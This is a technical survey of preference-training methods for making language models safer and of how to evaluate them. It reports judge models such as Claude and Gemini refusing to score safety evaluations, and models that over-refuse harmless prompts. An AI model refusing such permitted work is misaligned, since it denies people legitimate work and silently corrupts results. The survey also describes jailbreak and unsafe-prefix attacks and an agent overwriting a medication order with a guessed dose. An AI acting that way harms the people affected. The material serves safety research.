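A separate scaling factor keeps the overall size of the update the same as in DPO. Zhao and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter chat models on 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe prompts. With their method, Qwen2-7B responded safely to 92.0 per cent of the harmful requests in StrongReject, compared with 84.0 per cent for DPO and 86.5 per cent for SafeDPO. Adding only the weights to DPO brought it to 85.3 per cent, and adding only the scaling factor brought it to 86.6, so most of the gain depends on using both. Training took 1.9 hours instead of 1.5. But they used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so it is unknown how often these models refuse harmless prompts. On harmful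 prompts, the safe response tended to have the higher mutual information. If its value is twice that of the unsafe response and $\alpha$ is the recommended 1.5, the method pushes the unsafe response's probability down 2.8 times as strongly as it pushes the safe one's up, which could well make displacement worse.

*BSO* generalises SafeDPO. After the same swapping and dropping, it defines $R = e^{-m}$ for two safe responses and $R = e^{C-m}$ for a safe response preferred to an unsafe one, where $C$ is a penalty for being unsafe. Any of a large family of losses on $R$ then leads to the same best model in theory. SafeDPO's loss gives each pair a weight of $R/(1+R)$, which can't exceed 1. The recommended alternative gives it a weight of

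$$\frac{R^{a+1} + R^{-a}}{4}$$

which starts at 0.5 for two safe responses and can grow without limit for a safe–unsafe pair. On models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, this gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods tested, including Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO. It is sensitive to its settings. The best results on the smaller model came with $C = 30$ and $a = 0.2$, and both measures collapsed when $a$ reached 0.6. Taken literally, the best setting gives a safe–unsafe pair a starting weight of about $10^{15}$, so a single such pair would drown out every other pair in its batch. Clipping the gradient, which the training setup does, presumably keeps this from wrecking the model, but it leaves little of the argument that pairs of two safe responses keep a steady influence. The evaluation also had no separate test of over-refusal.

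Cat-DPO (2026) sets a separate constraint for each category of harm. Suppose a model's average harm score is −4 for violence, −3 for privacy and +3 for drugs. The overall average is about −1.3, so the model meets a single limit of zero while regularly giving dangerous advice about drugs. A limit for each category reveals the failure on drugs, and training can put more weight on safety there without making the model more cautious about privacy. However, the data need category labels, and rare categories may have too few examples for a reliable estimate. If each limit applies to an average, safe responses can still offset unsafe ones within a category.

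### Choosing an objective

| Developer's situation | Reasonable choice | What it needs | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the computing power for reinforcement learning and a target for average harm | Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, many prompts | An average limit lets some unsafe responses through |
| Has helpfulness pairs and a good safety scorer | MODPO | Pairs and a score for each response | Conflicting pairs lose influence but don't reverse |
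| Has separate helpfulness and safety datasets | SACPO | Two training runs | The second run can undo part of the first |
| Has settled on one order of priorities | BFPO | A merged ranking | The balance is fixed before training |
| Puts safety first and has yes-or-no labels | SafeDPO | Helpfulness pairs with safety labels | Over-refusal |
| The same, with time to tune | BSO | The same data | Very sensitive to its settings |
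| Has a helpful fine-tuned model and worries about over-refusal | Suan | Pairs of a safe and an unsafe response | More attacks succeed than with DPO |
| Cares mainly about resisting direct harmful requests | B-DPO | Ordinary pairs and one extra pass over them | Unknown over-refusal |
| Has to control particular kinds of harm | Cat-DPO | Category labels | Few examples of rare categories |

For most teams that already have a good fine-tuned model, DPO with well-chosen pairs is a sensible baseline. Suan is an easy next experiment for them because it uses the same data and needs no extra model. A team with a strict safety requirement should probably start with SafeDPO and add look-alike prompts.

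These recommendations rest heavily on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The main comparisons for SafeDPO, Suan, B-DPO and BSO used its training pairs, and Self-MOA was compared with MODPO trained on the same data. *BSO* also took its test prompts from the dataset and its main scores from the Peking University group's own reward and cost models. The dataset has plenty of contrast between safe and unsafe text, so a method that does well on it may do worse on subtler data, where both responses are refusals or the harm lies in one sentence of a long answer.

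The one attempt to check Suan on other data adds little evidence. Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, but reported only answer quality. On AlpacaEval, each method's scores for all eight models equal its PKU-SafeRLHF scores multiplied by a constant, to within rounding: 0.88 for DPO, 0.90 for IPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO and 0.92 for Suan. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so these figures need an explanation before anyone counts them as independent evidence. The code is public, so anyone considering the method could first rerun one or two of the eight models on a different dataset without much work.

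## Testing the model and recognising a failed run

The loss and the margin measure how a model scores a fixed set of pairs, not what it will write in response to a user. To test this, a developer has to run the model on at least three kinds of new prompts and score each kind separately.

| Prompts | Score | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain and disguised | Attack success rate | The model still complies |
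| Look-alikes | Over-refusal rate | The model refuses because of the wording |
| Ordinary tasks | Answer quality or accuracy | Training damaged other skills |

Evaluators should run the same test on the fine-tuned model from before preference training, because a low attack success rate in the final model could be due to the earlier fine-tuning.

Language models are prone to error when they sort prompts into harmful ones and harmless look-alikes. *OR-Bench* (2024) found that they react to keywords. A question about which methods of stock trading are illegal could count as toxic because it contained the word "illegal". To avoid this, the developers had a lightly moderated model answer the prompt, then checked whether the answer was harmful.

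### How a combined score misleads

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) trained OPT-350M, a small Meta model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Four versions of the model responded to 50 harmful prompts and 50 ordinary ones, and a reward model scored the responses. A response to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored at least −3, and a response to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2. The combined score is the average of the harmless rate and the helpful rate.

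| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

The abstract states that SFT followed by DPO did best on every metric, but SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness. DPO alone made the model less harmless but raised its combined score by 9 points. If each refusal counted as harmless and unhelpful, a model that refused every prompt would get a combined score of 50, higher than the DPO-only model.

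The differences in harmlessness are also small. The four rates correspond to 21, 24, 18 and 22 responses out of 50. SFT followed by DPO had the lowest average reward on the harmful prompts, at −3.68 against −3.60 for the base model. The experiment therefore shows very little about safety, but the rise in helpful responses from 11 to 33 is too large to be due to chance.

Pant names several limits. In many pairs, the two responses are about equally harmful. DPO ran for one pass over the data and trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), while SFT ran for two passes. The base model often gave empty or irrelevant replies, which the reward model scores very low, so an empty reply to a harmful prompt could count as harmful. Pant suggests using human raters or separate reward models in future work.

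The choice of prompts is another weakness. Pant picked harmful prompts by searching for "kill", "murder" or "rape", which would also select a harmless question about killing a Python process.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose one model responds safely to 15 of 16 harmful prompts and another to 12. The rates, 94 and 75 per cent, look far apart. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts:

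$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, which gives a 95 per cent interval, the first model's true rate could be from about 72 to 99 per cent and the second's from about 51 to 90. The ranges overlap so much that the test can't show which model is safer. With 94 and 75 safe responses out of 100, the ranges would be 88 to 97 per cent and 66 to 82 per cent, and the difference would be clear.

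When both models respond to the same prompts, a paired test (McNemar's) is more sensitive, because it uses only the prompts on which they differ. Even so, it can't establish a difference between the models from the small test's results. At best, the second model also fails on the one prompt where the first model fails, which leaves three prompts that all favour the first model. If the models were equally good, all three prompts would favour the same model one time in four by chance.

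### Three DPO runs that changed nothing

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) give the 94 and 75 per cent figures in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* to explain why they abandoned a 16-prompt test. Their model has 1.72 billion parameters and was trained from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. After fine-tuning on 291,223 general examples, it refused only about 1 to 3 per cent of harmful prompts.

They tried DPO three times, twice on the previous generation of the model and once on this one. The first attempt used pairs from the harmful part of an existing Portuguese dataset, none of which the model had written. That run over-optimised the model without making it safer. The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs from another group and also failed.

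In the second attempt, each pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer the model itself had given, and $\beta$ was 0.1. A 24-step run had almost no effect. After a 153-step run, the margin was 1.03 and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, but it refused none of the 16 held-out harmful prompts.

A DPO margin has no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues call this one perfect. At this $\beta$, a margin of 1.03 means that the gap between the two log-probabilities moved by 10.3 in favour of the refusal. If the harmful answer's log-probability was 30 higher than the refusal's under the reference model, it would still be about 20 higher under the trained model. An accuracy of 100 per cent only means that the gap moved in the right direction for every pair.

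Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the failure either. The preferred refusals had an average implicit reward of +0.85, so a typical refusal became about 5,000 times more likely, though it may still have been far too unlikely for the model to write.

Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO's training figures compare two complete, fixed responses, while in use the model has to choose its own first word. This explanation fits the arithmetic. They also conclude that DPO can train perfectly and change nothing when a model is strongly inclined to comply, but this run doesn't support that claim. The pairs still had an update weight of about 0.26, roughly half the starting value, so the model could have learned more from them, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might have worked. The run is much better evidence against trusting the training figures. Sampling a few dozen responses during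 the run would have exposed the problem, as would comparing the two responses' log-probabilities directly, without the reference model.

### What worked for Manacá

Menezes and colleagues then used SFT, with refusals as the target responses to harmful prompts. They mixed in helpful answers to harmless requests and examples from the general data, and needed three rounds to get the mixture right. The percentages below come from 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

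| Round | Refusals in training | Helpful answers | General examples | Safe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The first round went wrong because the number of refusals in the training data grew greatly while the number of general examples stayed at 200. General examples fell from about half of the mixture to a tenth, and the model refused half of the harmless prompts. Restoring their share fixed most of the problem. The model still refused some requests from people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so the third round repeated good answers to such requests in the training data.

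Over-refusal clearly fell between the first and last rounds, from 17 prompts to 4. Safety results changed by only one or two prompts, which could easily be noise.

They also varied the general share from 10 to 60 per cent while keeping the refusals and helpful answers fixed. The combined score below is the harmonic mean of the safety rate and the share of harmless prompts answered. For 30 per cent, the number of harmless prompts refused is calculated from the paper's combined score.

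| General share | Safe responses, out of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, out of 34 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 | 80.7 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 | 92.1 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 | 90.7 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 | 90.9 |

Menezes and colleagues identify 40 to 50 per cent as the best range and recommend 40. They say this range beats the extremes on both measures, but the runs with up to 30 per cent were safer, and 60 per cent scores slightly above 50 on their own combined measure. From 30 per cent upwards, neighbouring runs differ by at most three prompts on either measure, and each share had only one run. Training also grew from about 2,000 examples to 4,500 across the scan, so the share wasn't the only thing that changed. The scan does show that 10 per cent was too little. Menezes and colleagues call the best range exploratory and want 150 to 300 prompts per category before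 relying on it.

The final comparison used 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. The third-round model refused 97.2 per cent of the harmful ones, with an interval of 94.1 to 98.7, and 9.2 per cent of the harmless ones. The safest of four other Portuguese models, Tucano2-qwen, refused 70.6 per cent of the harmful prompts, so this safety result is solid. TeenyTinyLlama had the lowest over-refusal rate, 5.4 per cent, but it complied with nearly everything and refused only 3.2 per cent of the harmful prompts.

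Manacá and Tucano2-qwen each refused 17 harmless prompts, but they had no refused prompt in common. Models with the same over-refusal rate can therefore behave quite differently, so it is worth reading the failures as well as counting them.

The researchers took several steps to make the comparison fair. They gave each model prompts in its own format where it had one. An early version of Manacá gave irrelevant answers in unfamiliar formats, such as describing a photograph when asked about photosynthesis. Up to 32 per cent of responses were cut off at 512 tokens, so the researchers generated them all again with a limit of 1,024. They also searched the training data for overlaps with the benchmarks and found none for the safety and over-refusal prompts.

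An automatic check marked six responses to harmful prompts as non-refusals. In a manual review, Menezes and colleagues found that four were refusals with unexpected wording and one was a real failure. They report a true failure rate of 1 in 218 but don't account for the sixth response.

Their tests of ordinary ability are less informative. Manacá scored about as well as random guessing on three Brazilian exams before and after safety training, so any damage would hardly have shown in its scores. Its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 27.8 to 22.2 per cent.

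### When the judge refuses to judge

In one of the ordinary tests, a Claude model judged responses in several categories, including responses to six safety prompts. It refused to score any model's response to two of the safety prompts. The API returned each refusal as a normal reply with no error, so the software averaged the remaining four scores and nobody noticed. The same thing had happened in all eight of the project's earlier reports. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored responses beside every average and count the judge's refusals.

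Every model was missing scores for the same two prompts, so the gaps did not favour any model. But the prompts a judge refuses to score are probably among the most sensitive, so the average may reflect only the milder part of the test.

Other judge models have also blocked requests. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third judge in a study of content moderation. According to a summary by Lantern, Gemini blocked every attempt on safety grounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task.

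### Errors in the scores a judge does give

Even a good judge can distort a low attack success rate. If a share $t$ of responses is truly unsafe, the judge will report

$$t\,(1 - \text{share of unsafe responses missed}) + (1 - t)\,(\text{share of safe responses flagged})$$

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error for four safety judges on 100 human-labelled responses. They then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories and tested the judges again. People gave the stories the same labels as the originals.

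| Judge | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Unsafe responses missed when told as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |

If 10 per cent of a model's responses are unsafe, WildGuard would flag about 21 per cent, given its error rates on the original responses, and more than half of the flagged responses would be false alarms. HarmBench's judge would flag 29 per cent. The change of style matters because preference training often alters how a model writes. A model that starts to write more narratively could appear safer without being safer.

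The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply them to six models' responses to 400 requests. Across the versions, the measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle often swapped.

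Most of the disagreement was about copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4, so the headline figure is less alarming for requests about violence or weapons. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which wording was most accurate. The analysis also left out the 4.6 per cent of judgments that the software couldn't read, which made the test smaller.

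LLM judges agree with each other less when the harm is subtle. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of responses about overt harms, such as violence, and responses about regulated matters, such as financial advice. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. On the safety of English responses, alpha was 0.60 for overt harms and −0.04 for regulated advice.

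The judges still gave matching verdicts on regulated advice about 74 per cent of the time. Such a figure means little when most labels are the same, because two judges that each mark 90 per cent of responses safe at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. A panel of judges therefore does not guarantee reliability, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise reporting both kinds of agreement.

Judge models also tend to rate refusals more favourably than users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two responses to their own prompt. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 per cent of the time with users, 31 per cent with GPT-4o and 27 per cent with Llama 3 70B. The gap is partly because the judge models declare fewer ties. Users and GPT-4o marked ethical refusals as the loser about equally often,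 in 51 and 50 per cent of cases. But GPT-4o did not rate refusals on technical grounds more favourably than users did, once Pasch accounted for response length and other factors, so it does seem to prefer ethical refusals specifically.

Users aren't neutral judges of safety, since someone who asks for something harmful wants an answer. For harmless prompts, though, this bias could hide over-refusal. It may also have contributed to the gap between human and automatic helpfulness scores for SafeDPO.

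A polite addition can also mislead a judge. In one example from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model gave step-by-step advice on using a spokesperson's likeness without permission in a fake advertisement. The judge accepted the response because it ended with a short section on ethics.

Better instructions may not fix all of this. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions. A developer with an unusual safety policy therefore can't assume that a judge will follow it just because it is in the prompt.

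The most useful precaution is to label a sample by hand. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word refusals, compared GPT-5.5's labels with human ones on 100 examples before using it to label 3,200 responses. None of those 100 examples appeared in GPT-5.5's instructions.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model can pass all of these tests even if its refusals depend almost entirely on the first few tokens of its response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with their base models and found that, on harmful requests, the two differed mainly in those tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

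Those openings reduce harmful responses even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to 16.4 per cent when its response began with "I cannot". Training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it the opening.

The probability of an unsafe response $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

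Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If training drives the first factor to zero, the whole product is zero even if the second factor is still 1. The model has then learned not to start the unsafe response, but would still finish it after producing the first token.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example responses don't begin with harmful advice and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after an unsafe opening. DPO does train on complete unsafe responses, but it can make them improbable by lowering the probability of only their first tokens.

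*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. Any developer with a set of unsafe responses can make the same token-by-token comparison of the model before and after training.

Newer papers report the same weakness. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) also found that safety training changes early positions most and later ones very little. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes current models' safety as strong but shallow.

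### Training the model to recover

The remedy is to add examples in which the response starts unsafely and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues made 256 of these recovery examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of an unsafe response. They mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour from changing. After this training, the model rarely continued an unsafe response. Its knowledge score hardly changed, while its score for general answers fell from 51.8 to 49.5.

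Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, built an objective around recovery examples, called DOOR. For a refusal $y_s$, an unsafe response $y_h$ and a random cut-off $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta\big(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k}\big) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\Big)$$

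The first term is SFT on a refusal that follows the start of an unsafe response. The second lowers the probability of the unsafe response. Unlike in DPO, the push towards the refusal doesn't weaken as the gap between the two responses grows, because the terms are separate. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. Both methods also train on ordinary instructions.

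The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. All the trained models used recovery examples, and HellaSwag is a test of everyday reasoning.

| Training | Unsafe after an unsafe opening | Refusals on XSTest | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.7% | 40.9% | 57.7% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 45.6% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 40.7% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.0% | 57.3% |

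Most of the improvement comes from the recovery examples, since plain SFT on them does nearly as well as DOOR. DPO benefits from them too but recovers less often. The examples don't cover long conversations that become harmful gradually, and none of the methods helped much there.

The XSTest column is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues present it as over-refusal, but 41 per cent would be very high for the starting model on harmless prompts. Harmful prompts make up 44 per cent of the full XSTest, so a model that refused only those would score 44 per cent. If the column covers both kinds of prompt, readers can't tell from it whether recovery training causes over-refusal.

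The model may learn to refuse after harmless text, because a random cut-off ends some openings before anything harmful appears. Zhao and colleagues mention this risk. A developer could choose cut-offs that include something clearly unsafe, and add harmless prompts whose answers continue normally.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The margin and accuracy look good, but responses haven't changed | The reference model favoured the unsafe responses by more than training has made up | Sample responses during training, and compare the two log-probabilities without the reference model |
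| The loss is near zero after a few steps | A shortcut, such as the style of one writer | Whether the two sides of each pair differ in source, length or stock phrases |
| The preferred responses become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Which responses have gained probability, and whether the pairs are too similar |
| Over-refusal jumps after adding refusals | Harmless examples now make up a smaller share of the data | The share of each kind of example, and refusals on look-alikes |
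| The combined score rises | A gain on one goal hides a loss on the other | Each rate separately, against the model before training |
| Two versions differ by a few responses | Chance | Intervals and a paired test, on a few hundred prompts |
| There are fewer scores than prompts | The judge refused, or the software couldn't read its verdict | The number of scores for each prompt, and the missing responses by hand |
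| Rewording the judge's instructions changes the result | Borderline content, especially copyright | Human labels on a sample, and results for each category |
| A phrase search and a judge disagree about refusals | The model refuses in new words, or apologises and then complies | The disputed responses by hand |
| Scores on ordinary tasks are at chance before and after training | The tasks are too hard to reveal damage | Easier tasks that the starting model can do |
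| Nearly every refusal has the same opening, and unsafe text is suppressed only at the start | Refusals that depend on the first few words | Changes in probability at each position of unsafe responses |

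## Setting the balance between safety and helpfulness

Each trained model can be plotted as a point on a graph of safety against helpfulness. A model is inferior if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining models form the trade-off curve. A developer who moves along this curve trades some of one quality for more of the other. A Pareto improvement on a model raises one measure without lowering the other.

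In Cherednichenko and Klypa's eight-model comparison, SafeDPO refused fewer harmless prompts than DPO and fewer attacks succeeded against it, so it was a Pareto improvement on those two measures. It was not a Pareto improvement if answer quality counts as a third measure, because its ordinary answers were worse than DPO's. Choosing Suan over SafeDPO involves a trade-off, since Suan refused fewer harmless prompts but more attacks succeeded against it.

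One result per method rarely shows whether a new method has shifted the trade-off curve between safety and helpfulness or only picked a different point on it. To find out, a developer has to vary a setting of each method, such as the weight on safety, and compare the resulting curves. A simple baseline is to send each prompt to one of two existing models at random. If one model scores 90 for safety and 50 for helpfulness, and the other scores 60 and 80, an even split gives averages of 75 and 65, halfway along the straight line between them. A training method that only reaches that line does no better than mixing the two models at random.

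### How much safety data, and which kind

The most obvious way to adjust the balance is to change the amount of safety data. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed different amounts of safety data into about 260,000 general examples and trained two chat models with DPO. The table shows the share of safe responses to 10,000 difficult prompts from the researchers' own search app, and average accuracy on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and code.

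| Safety examples | Llama 3: safe responses | Llama 3: general ability | Qwen2: safe responses | Qwen2: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8% | 67.3% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| 20,000 | 70.9% | 67.3% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| 60,000 | 77.6% | 59.8% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| 14,000 selected, with a modified loss | 90.2% | 67.9% | 90.8% | 80.4% |

The first 20,000 examples made both models at least 15 points safer with almost no loss of ability. The next 40,000 added less than 7 points of safety and reduced ability by about 8 points.

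Tan and colleagues describe the later state as "over safe", but accuracy tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 82.2 to 72.7 per cent between the two DPO runs, which could be due to refusal, forgetting or both. The best proportion of safety data also seems to depend on the set-up. In Manacá's data scan, over-refusal was worst when general examples made up only a tenth of the mixture, whereas in Tan and colleagues' experiment, ability dropped while general examples still made up four-fifths.

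The kind of safety data matters too. Tan and colleagues sort prompts into three groups: those that mention something dangerous without malicious intent, those that show malicious intent without mentioning anything dangerous, and those that do both. Safety on prompts with only malicious intent improved little beyond about 3,000 training examples of that kind, while safety on prompts with only dangerous content kept rising as the data grew.

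They attribute the difference to knowledge. Acetaminophen is a common painkiller, while acetomorphine is another name for heroin. A model that doesn't know the word "acetomorphine" can't respond to it safely, however strongly it prefers safe responses. Letting the trained model look up information and check its own answer raised its safety on such prompts from 72.9 to 90.1 per cent, while its general ability stayed around 80. Some apparent failures of safety training are therefore gaps in knowledge, which are slow to fill with more preference pairs.

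The selected set contains 10,000 examples with dangerous content, 3,000 with malicious intent and 1,000 with both. Its results look like a large Pareto improvement, but they are not due to the data alone. The modified loss counts a preferred response only if its reward is above the batch average, and a rejected response only if its reward is at or below that average. Tan and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, this loss produced safer models than ordinary DPO. On the public BeaverTails test, 60,000 examples with ordinary DPO gave slightly safer models than the selected set did.

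### Choosing pairs that differ from each other

A developer who already has plenty of pairs can also train on a fraction of them. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, selected 30,000 pairs (11.6 per cent) from a pool of 259,000 drawn from five safety datasets. For each pair, the method subtracts the model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. The difference is a direction that roughly indicates how training on the pair would change the model, so two pairs with nearly the same direction have nearly the same effect.

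To compare directions across datasets, the method takes the main directions of the largest dataset as a common set of axes and adds further axes for whatever is peculiar to each of the others. It then builds the selection one pair at a time, mainly by how much each new pair would increase

$$\log\det(L_S + \varepsilon I), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j\, K_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the strength of pair $i$, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of pairs $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. For two pairs, the determinant without that constant is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - K_{12}^2)$. If both have a strength of 1, the determinant is 0.99 at a similarity of 0.1 and 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9, so a near-duplicate adds much less than an equally strong pair that points in a different direction.

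The table compares this selection with a random one and with the whole pool. Resistance is 100 per cent minus the average attack success rate on four tests. Utility is the average score on two tests, one of truthfulness and one involving toxic statements.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B: resistance | Llama 3.2 3B: utility | Gemma 3 1B: resistance | Gemma 3 1B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 52.5% | 61.6% | 41.0% |
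| 30,000 at random | 81.1% | 54.1% | 69.2% | 43.5% |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 96.6% | 57.6% | 77.3% | 47.1% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 74.4% | 45.9% |

On the Llama model, the selected pairs kept 95 per cent of the gain in resistance and 66 per cent of the gain in utility. The random pairs kept only 28 per cent of the gain in resistance, so most of the benefit came from the selection. On the smaller Gemma model, the selected pairs did better than the full pool.

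DOG-DPO's advantage over simpler methods is less certain. On the same Llama model, choosing pairs with a reward model gave a resistance of 96.0 per cent. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on 30,000 random pairs cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, from 81.7 to 6.5 per cent, while DOG-DPO cut it to 0.2 per cent.

Selecting pairs by strength alone raised the AutoDAN attack's success rate from 2.9 to 21.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the strongest pairs being so similar to each other. Several of the recipes for building pairs keep only those with a clear contrast, which could cause the same problem unless the developer also checks for variety.

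Neither utility test measures over-refusal, which was a problem for one rival method. SDPO, which trains a model once to decide which pairs to keep, stopped every attack in three of four tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it also refused 39 per cent of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Zhang and colleagues report no such failure for DOG-DPO, but a model trained on a smaller dataset can still learn to refuse too much if a refusal is the preferred response in most of the selected pairs.

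### Refusals through SFT, answers through preference pairs

A developer can also address safety and over-refusal in separate training stages. SFT on good refusals makes the model safer, and later training on preference pairs that rank an answer above a needless refusal limits over-refusal. The developer can then adjust the amount or weight of one kind of data without changing the other.

Several earlier results fit this division. SFT made Manacá refuse after DPO had failed to. In experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Karaman and colleagues, applying DPO after SFT reduced over-refusal with little or no loss of safety.

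SFT may teach refusal better than DPO because its loss directly raises the probability of a refusal, which helps when the model almost never refuses. DPO can widen the gap between the probabilities of a refusal and one harmful answer while leaving many other harmful answers likely. DPO can reduce over-refusal more easily because needless refusals are short and alike, so lowering the probability of a few typical ones, especially their opening words, also makes most others less likely.

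Some developers train with an SFT loss on refusals and an equally weighted preference loss on helpfulness pairs at the same time. This division isn't a rule, though. SFT on refusals caused the severe over-refusal in the experiments by Xue and colleagues, and preference pairs may not be able to correct over-refusal that severe.

### Safety first, helpfulness second

If a developer trains a model on safety and then on helpfulness, the helpfulness training may undo the safety training. Plaut (2026) tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* with agents, language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a 144-task benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools.

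Most of the requests are legitimate. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen 2.5 model guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing order. After safety training, it asked for the dose. On a scale from 0 to 3, a judge model gave the guess 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and gave the question 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent can score 3 on both by using its tools to find a safe course of action and then taking it.

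Plaut made the preference pairs by running 27 language models on every task, which gave 3,888 attempts, and having two judge models score each attempt for safety and helpfulness. Each pair contains two attempts at the same task whose scores differ by at least 2 points. Depending on the judge, this produced 11,073 or 13,380 pairs for safety and 10,151 or 12,889 for helpfulness. A combined set, based on the average of the safety and helpfulness scores, had only 2,093 or 3,580.

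Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were then trained with DPO on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, or on the combined pairs. In two-stage training, the model from the first stage was the reference for the second. Half the tasks were used for training and half for testing, with three different splits. Models trained on one judge's scores were tested with the other judge.

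Plaut had expected the released models to behave safely and then to lose that behaviour. But they were already unsafe, as were 15 other open-weight models, which typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The study therefore trained the models on safety before testing whether helpfulness training would undo it. If $S$ is the safety score after safety training, $H$ the score after helpfulness training and $SH$ the score after safety and then helpfulness training, the share of the safety gain that survives is

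$$\frac{SH - H}{S - H}$$

For example, scores of 2.5, 1.3 and 2.3 would mean that 83 per cent of the safety gain survives. Swapping safety and helpfulness in the formula gives the share of a helpfulness gain that survives later safety training.

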